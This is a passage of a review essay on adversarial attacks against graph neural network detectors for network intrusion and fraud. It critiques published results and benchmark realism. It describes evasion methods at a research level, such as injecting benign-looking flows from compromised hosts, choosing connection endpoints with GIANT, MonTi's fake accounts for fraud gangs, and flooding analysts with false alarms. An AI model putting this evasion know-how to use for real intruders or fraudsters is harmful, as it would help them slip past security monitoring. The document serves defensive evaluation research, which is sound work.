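Attacks that raised confidence were less reliable. In six of 20 combinations of graph and calibration method, ECE was lower after the attack than before it, although Dang and colleagues call these attacks consistently effective. This can happen if the model was underconfident before the attack. For example, if its predictions are right 90% of the time, an attack that raises its confidence from 80% to 92% improves its calibration.

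They also argue that more accurate models are more vulnerable to both kinds of attack. This makes sense for attacks that lower confidence. If a model with K classes is right with probability a, and the attack lowers its confidence to 1/K everywhere, the gap is a − 1/K, which grows with accuracy. For attacks that raise confidence, they give the error as

ECE = [ (K − 2) · a + 1 ] / K

For a seven-class model that is always right, the accuracy a is 1 and the formula gives a calibration error of 6/7. The error should be zero if the model is also fully confident, because it is then perfectly calibrated. The proof appears to count correct predictions of other classes as errors. When a model is fully confident in every prediction, the gap between its confidence and accuracy is 1 − a, so more accurate models are less vulnerable to this kind of attack.

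## Constraints in deployed detection systems

In most of the experiments so far, the attacker edits the graph directly. In a deployed system, the operator builds the graph from events such as network connections, payments or posts, and an outsider can influence the graph only by causing more events. Text-level attacks work within this limit, unlike embedding-level attacks. Security researchers call the attacker's possible actions the problem space and the model's inputs the feature space.

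### From an action to a model's input

In network intrusion detection, several steps separate an intruder's actions from the graph that the detector analyses. The intruder controls only the first step, which is running a program on a computer. The computer then sends packets, and a router copies them to software that summarises each communication as a flow record, which lists its endpoints, duration, and number of bytes and packets. A graph-based detector builds its graph from these records.

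Verkerken, D'hooge and colleagues (2026) propose in *What is the Problem Space?* that evaluations start from that step. Suppose an attacker controls a set of hosts H and pursues a goal G through operations O. The paper defines a "host-space perturbation" as any other operations O′ that achieve G from the same hosts. The attacker gets no extra machines or privileges. The change in the model's input need not be small, and the attack may still be detected.

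Of the 316 papers collected for one review, 201 tested attacks on detectors. None of the 201 had an attacker change their behaviour on a host. Most edited recorded data instead, and only 12 collected new data from a real network. Editing recordings is an unreliable substitute because a real change in behaviour can have side effects, such as lost or retransmitted packets, that the edits don't reproduce.

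One experiment illustrated the effect of a small action by changing one setting of a password-guessing tool in a home network with more than 35 active devices. Five ordinary classifiers were trained on traffic from one setting and tested on traffic from the other. Four caught nothing, and the fifth caught 49% of the malicious flows. When the training and test settings were swapped, three caught nothing and two were unaffected. The abstract's claim that such detectors "cannot detect any attempt" after the change is therefore too strong. Each classifier was trained on only one setting, so training on both might solve much of the problem.

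None of these classifiers was a GNN, but the result applies to graph attacks too. Most attacks on models are designed to find the smallest harmful change to the input, whereas an intruder looks for the easiest change in behaviour, which may alter every feature at once.

### What an intruder can do to a flow graph

*Problem space structural adversarial attacks for Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Venturi, Stabili and Marchetti, 2024) applies these limits to GNNs. It assumes an intruder who has already compromised at least one machine and knows some other endpoints in the network. The intruder suspects that a GNN is monitoring the traffic but doesn't know its settings, and can't access the software that produces the flow records or the graph.

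Detection systems that classify network flows use two kinds of graph. In a flow graph, the nodes are endpoints and the edges are flows, so the detector classifies edges. In a line graph, each flow is a node, and two flows are linked if they share an endpoint, so the detector classifies nodes. An extra flow therefore adds an edge to the flow graph and a node to the line graph.

The attack has to meet four conditions:

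- It can only add to the graph. Deleting a flow would require access to the recording software, which is usually among the best-protected parts of a network.
- The original intrusion must still work. Adding separate traffic leaves it unchanged, so this condition is easier to meet than in an attack that alters the malicious flows themselves.
- The added flows must look like real communication to a person who inspects them.
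- They must survive any filters that act before the model.

Venturi and colleagues describe four ways an intruder can add to the graph. The intruder can open harmless connections from a compromised machine, send more malicious traffic from it, contact endpoints that are not yet in the graph, or forge traffic to look as if it came from a machine the intruder doesn't control. The researchers left forged traffic out of their experiments because many networks block it.

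### Feature attacks fail where structural attacks succeed

Graph-based detectors had already done well against attacks on flow features. Pujol-Perich, Suárez-Varela and colleagues (2021), in *Unveiling the potential of Graph Neural Networks for robust Intrusion Detection*, argued that a detector should learn how flows relate to one another instead of judging each one separately. They tested their model on malicious traffic with altered packet sizes and timing, and according to Venturi and colleagues, it kept its weighted F1 score of 0.99. (F1 combines precision, the share of alerts that are correct, with recall, the share of malicious flows that the detector catches. Recall is also called the detection rate.)

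Venturi and colleagues compared feature attacks with structural ones on two public datasets. CTU-13 contains traffic from several botnets (networks of infected computers), and ToN-IoT contains attacks on internet-connected devices. They trained a separate detector for each of five botnets and eight other kinds of attack, with ten benign flows for every malicious one. The two models were E-GraphSAGE, which takes flow graphs as input, and LineGraphSAGE, which takes line graphs. The models' average F1 scores on clean data were between 0.94 and 0.99.

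The feature attack increased the duration, bytes or packets of malicious flows in 135 ways. On CTU-13, the largest increases reduced the detection rate of a random forest, a standard model that ignores the graph, to about 10%. The detection rates of both GNNs fell very little.

The structural attack added harmless connections from the compromised nodes to random destinations, without changing the malicious flows. With one added flow per compromised node, E-GraphSAGE missed most of the malicious flows from the botnets. LineGraphSAGE was more robust, but in most of the botnet tests its detection rate was below 50% once the attack added more than five flows per node. Because a GNN uses neighbouring flows, it is less sensitive to changes in a single flow but vulnerable to an attacker who can add neighbours.

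Adding malicious flows was less reliable. It often lowered the detection rate at first, but for five kinds of attack the rate rose again as more flows were added, probably because they formed a pattern that the detector recognised.

### How many connections is "one"?

Venturi and colleagues conclude that a single new communication from the compromised nodes is usually enough. But each node in their flow graph is a combination of address and port, so one infected computer can account for thousands of nodes. The next table shows what one added flow per compromised node amounts to in their test data. The last two columns are calculated from the others and the total number of flows.

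| Malicious traffic | Malicious flows | Compromised nodes (flows added) | Malicious flows per compromised node | Added flows as share of all flows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neris botnet | 20,284 | 13,755 | 1.5 | 2.9% |
| Murlo botnet | 266 | 262 | 1.0 | 2.3% |
| Denial of service | 4,630 | 202 | 22.9 | 0.2% |

The attack on the Neris detector is modest as a share of traffic, but it requires 13,755 connections, one per node. At the highest setting, 20 per node, it requires 275,100, equal to 58% of the number of flows already in the graph.

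The table also suggests why the denial-of-service detectors, unlike the others, were hardly affected at any setting. Venturi and colleagues point to the small number of compromised nodes, and dilution may also matter. If a node has one malicious flow, adding one harmless flow makes half of its traffic harmless. If it has 23, one added flow is 1 of 24, and even 20 are fewer than half.

The counting also affects their comparison between classes of action. They found that contacting new endpoints was much less efficient than adding connections between existing ones, since one new node had no visible effect. But one new node with one connection adds one flow in total, while the "single" connection in the other attack adds as many as 13,755. The new-node attack began to lower E-GraphSAGE's detection rate consistently at around 100 new nodes with five flows each, or 500 flows, which is about twice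 what the other attack adds for Murlo at its lowest setting. At 1,000 nodes with 20 flows each, the detection rate was close to zero for almost every kind of attack, but the 20,000 extra flows would nearly triple the traffic in the Murlo test graph, which anyone monitoring traffic volume would notice.

All these attacks ran on recorded network traffic. Each harmless connection was a copy of a benign flow from the test data, with its source replaced by a compromised node. Adding such connections is realistic for an attacker, but Verkerken and colleagues' warning about edited recordings still applies.

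### GIANT: choosing where to connect

The destinations in these attacks were random. Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *GIANT*, consider random changes too weak a test. They also object to attacks that assume a complete view of the graph or privileged access to the network. The GIANT attack adds flows without altering existing traffic, and it doesn't assume that the attacker knows how the detector builds its graph.

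GIANT first converts the flows into a hypothetical line graph of its own. It then adds new flows one at a time, choosing each flow's endpoints before optimising its features to do damage without standing out. Zhao and colleagues report that the attack is effective and transfers between detectors on two public datasets, one from internet-connected devices and one from cloud systems.

In a line graph, adding a flow is a node injection attack with unusually strict rules. The intruder chooses only the flow's two endpoints, and the flow is then linked to every other flow at either of them, whereas an attacker who injects a paper into Cora can link it to any 20 papers. If the compromised machine has three flows and the destination has 50, the new flow gets 53 links, and the intruder can't drop any of them. The features are also limited, because a flow record has to describe traffic that two machines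 could exchange.

### Training a detector on added connections

In *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks*, Galli, Venturi and colleagues (2025) use adversarial training against these attacks. They train E-GraphSAGE on clean traffic for 100 rounds, then for another 100 on traffic that includes altered copies of benign flows. Each copy keeps the original flow's features but connects two endpoints from the least connected 1% of the graph. The number of copies grows in five stages so that the model isn't trained on too many of them at once.

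The hardened detectors did about as well as the originals on clean traffic. On CTU-13 the average F1 score was 0.959 before hardening and 0.962 after it, and on ToN-IoT it rose from 0.994 to 0.995. The largest gain under attack was for the Menti botnet, where hardening raised the average detection rate from 2.7% to 92.6% when the intruder added harmless connections. These averages must leave out the unattacked graph, on which both detectors caught every malicious flow. The gains were smaller for several other kinds of malicious traffic, and no hardened detector caught everything under attack.

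Galli and colleagues note that adversarial training generally works only against attacks that resemble the training examples, and can give a false sense of robustness. Their own test has this weakness, because the defence trains on added benign flows and the most damaging attack in the test also adds them. All three attacks come from the earlier study, which shares three authors with this one, and none was designed against the defence. An adaptive attacker might, for example, connect to busy servers instead of rarely used endpoints.

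Both studies measure success under attack by the detection rate alone. A detector that flagged all traffic would score 100%, so false alarms need to be counted too. False alarms matter more in deployment than in the test data, where one flow in 11 is malicious. On clean CTU-13 traffic, the hardened detectors had an average precision of 97.4% and an average recall of 95.3%, which corresponds to a false alarm on about 0.25% of benign flows. With 1,000 benign flows for every malicious one, more than 70% of alerts would be false at the same rates.

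Published false-alarm rates may also be unreliable. *Are We There Yet?* (2025) retested graph-based intrusion detectors on three public datasets and a large new one from a company. It reports difficulty reproducing earlier results, particularly on false positives and robustness to attack.

### Attacks that cause alarms instead of preventing them

*REAL-IoT* (Zhan, Zhou and Haddadi, 2025) tested three graph-based detectors on flow graphs with one node per address. Removing up to 30% of the edges had almost no effect, but this matters little for security because an intruder can't remove them. Injecting nodes equal to 20% of the graph lowered E-GraphSAGE's accuracy from 90% to 73%. Its recall stayed at about 83% while its precision fell from 94% to 80%, meaning it caught about as much malicious traffic as before but raised more false alarms.

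An intruder trying to avoid detection would have gained nothing directly, but one trying to overwhelm security staff with alerts might have gained a lot. Venturi and colleagues had raised this possibility for added malicious traffic, but they measured only missed intrusions. The two studies may differ because a node representing a whole machine has more flows to dilute than one representing a single port.

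Another detector, Anomal-E, caught only 10% of malicious flows even on clean data. Injected nodes did not change this detection rate but lowered precision from 91% to 40%. If judged only by its detection rate, Anomal-E would seem perfectly robust, like the defence that cut every link in the Chameleon graph.

Zhan and colleagues also used language models to find and remove nodes that the injected traffic had targeted. On their larger graph, GPT-4o raised a detector's F1 score from 0.821 to 0.838. But the prompt identified which connections were original and which came from the synthetic attack, information a real operator wouldn't have.

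### Fraud detection

A fraud detector's graph might link accounts that pay each other or review the same products. *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks* (2024) describes itself as the first study of attacks on GNN-based fraud detectors. Its attack, MonTi, adds nodes to make a whole group of fraudulent accounts look legitimate. If V is the set of original nodes and V′ also includes the new ones, the added edges must satisfy

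E_in ⊂ (V′ × V′) \ (V × V)

The attacker can't delete links or link two existing accounts, so every added edge must have a new node on at least one end. Separate budgets limit how many nodes and edges the attacker can add. MonTi chooses the new nodes' attributes and links together. One new account can serve several members of the gang, so they don't each need their own.

The rule excludes the least plausible changes but treats all the others as equally easy. A new account might need a phone number, a payment card or an identity check, while a review link may require only a purchase and a few sentences. An attacker can create a payment link by sending money to a stranger, but a link in the other direction requires the stranger's cooperation. Some attributes can't be faked, such as a five-year history for an account opened today. A realistic budget would weight these actions separately and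 hold such attributes fixed.

### Costs and impossible links

The next table compares an unrestricted edge flip in a citation graph with what an outside attacker could plausibly do in three detection systems. The fake news entry is based on the retweet experiment by Foth and colleagues.

| Setting | What an addition costs | Who can make it | What is impossible | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
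| Citation benchmark with free edge flips | One unit of budget | The attacker, between any two papers | Nothing within the budget | Any wrong topic for the target |
| Intrusion detection | A connection that somebody might notice | Whoever controls a compromised machine | Deleting recorded flows; connecting two machines outside the attacker's control | A missed intrusion, or a flood of false alarms |
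| Fraud detection | An account, plus a payment, purchase or review for each link | A fraudster or a gang | Linking two strangers' accounts; erasing past transactions | Fraudulent accounts pass as legitimate |
| Fake-news detection | An account that shares the story | Whoever owns, hires or hijacks accounts | Removing other people's retweets | A false story passes as real |

An author who uploads papers is closer to the last three rows than to the first.

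### Which benchmark results lose their meaning

We can learn almost nothing about deployed detection systems from results that depend on deleting links. The same is true of attacks that mostly add links, because many of the added links connect nodes that the attacker doesn't control. Suppose an attacker controls 27 of Cora's 2,708 papers, or 1%. Only 2% of the about 3.7 million possible pairs include at least one of those papers. Metattack and the global versions of PGD and PR-BCD search all the pairs, so the damage reported for them with budgets of 5% or 10% of the edges is not an estimate of what this attacker could do.

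Targeted attacks are more relevant to deployed detection systems when the attacker controls the target, as a fraudster controls a fraudulent account. But the usual budget of one to five flips doesn't fit these systems, because an intruder may easily make thousands of extra connections, while a fraudster may struggle to open five convincing accounts.

The misclassification rate is the wrong measure for a detector because it treats all errors alike. On Cora, an attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong topic, and every topic counts equally. In intrusion detection, an attacker wants malicious traffic to pass as benign, while a benign flow that triggers an alert does harm of a different kind and severity. An evaluation should report these two types of error separately.

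Tests of whether a perturbation goes unnoticed also need to change. Node-centric homophily and filters such as GNNGuard compare the features of linked nodes. In Zhan and colleagues' flow graphs, the nodes start with uniform or learned vectors and the traffic features are on the edges, so comparing the initial features of two linked machines would reveal little. An operator would more likely notice an unusual number of connections, or a computer contacting machines it has never contacted before.

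Deployment constraints affect robustness certificates less than they affect attack results. A proof that covers every set of up to five edge flips also covers the few sets that a real attacker could make, provided the attacker stays within five flips and adds no nodes. An attack that succeeds with unrestricted flips doesn't show that a real attacker could succeed, because it may have used changes that no outsider could make.

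### Recorded data, live networks and real attacks

The evidence for structural attacks on graph-based intrusion detectors comes from recorded data. This is true of the experiments by Venturi et al., Galli et al., and Zhao et al., and of the node injections by Zhan et al. Many of the recordings contain real traffic, but the connections added by the attacks exist only in the files.

Two studies went further. Verkerken and colleagues carried out modified actions in a working home network, but tested models that don't use graphs and ran them on the captured traffic afterwards. Zhan and colleagues built a small physical network from five Raspberry Pi computers, one of which attacked three of the others. The GNNs caught about 96% of the malicious flows, and E-GraphSAGE had an F1 score of 0.91. But the attacks were ordinary floods and scans, not designed to evade the detector, so the test measured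 only how well the models handled unfamiliar traffic.

None of these studies tested a structural evasion attack on a GNN that was protecting a live network, and none documents a real intruder or fraudster who deliberately misled one. Such attacks may have happened without being reported, since a successful evasion triggers no alert and a company that discovers one has little reason to publish it.

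An operator could fill part of this gap with an authorised exercise. Testers would run a harmless simulated intrusion on approved machines, once normally and once with added connections, while the detector ran on live traffic. The operator would record whether the intrusion still worked with the added connections, how much of it the detector caught each time, how many false alarms the detector raised, and whether staff noticed the extra traffic.
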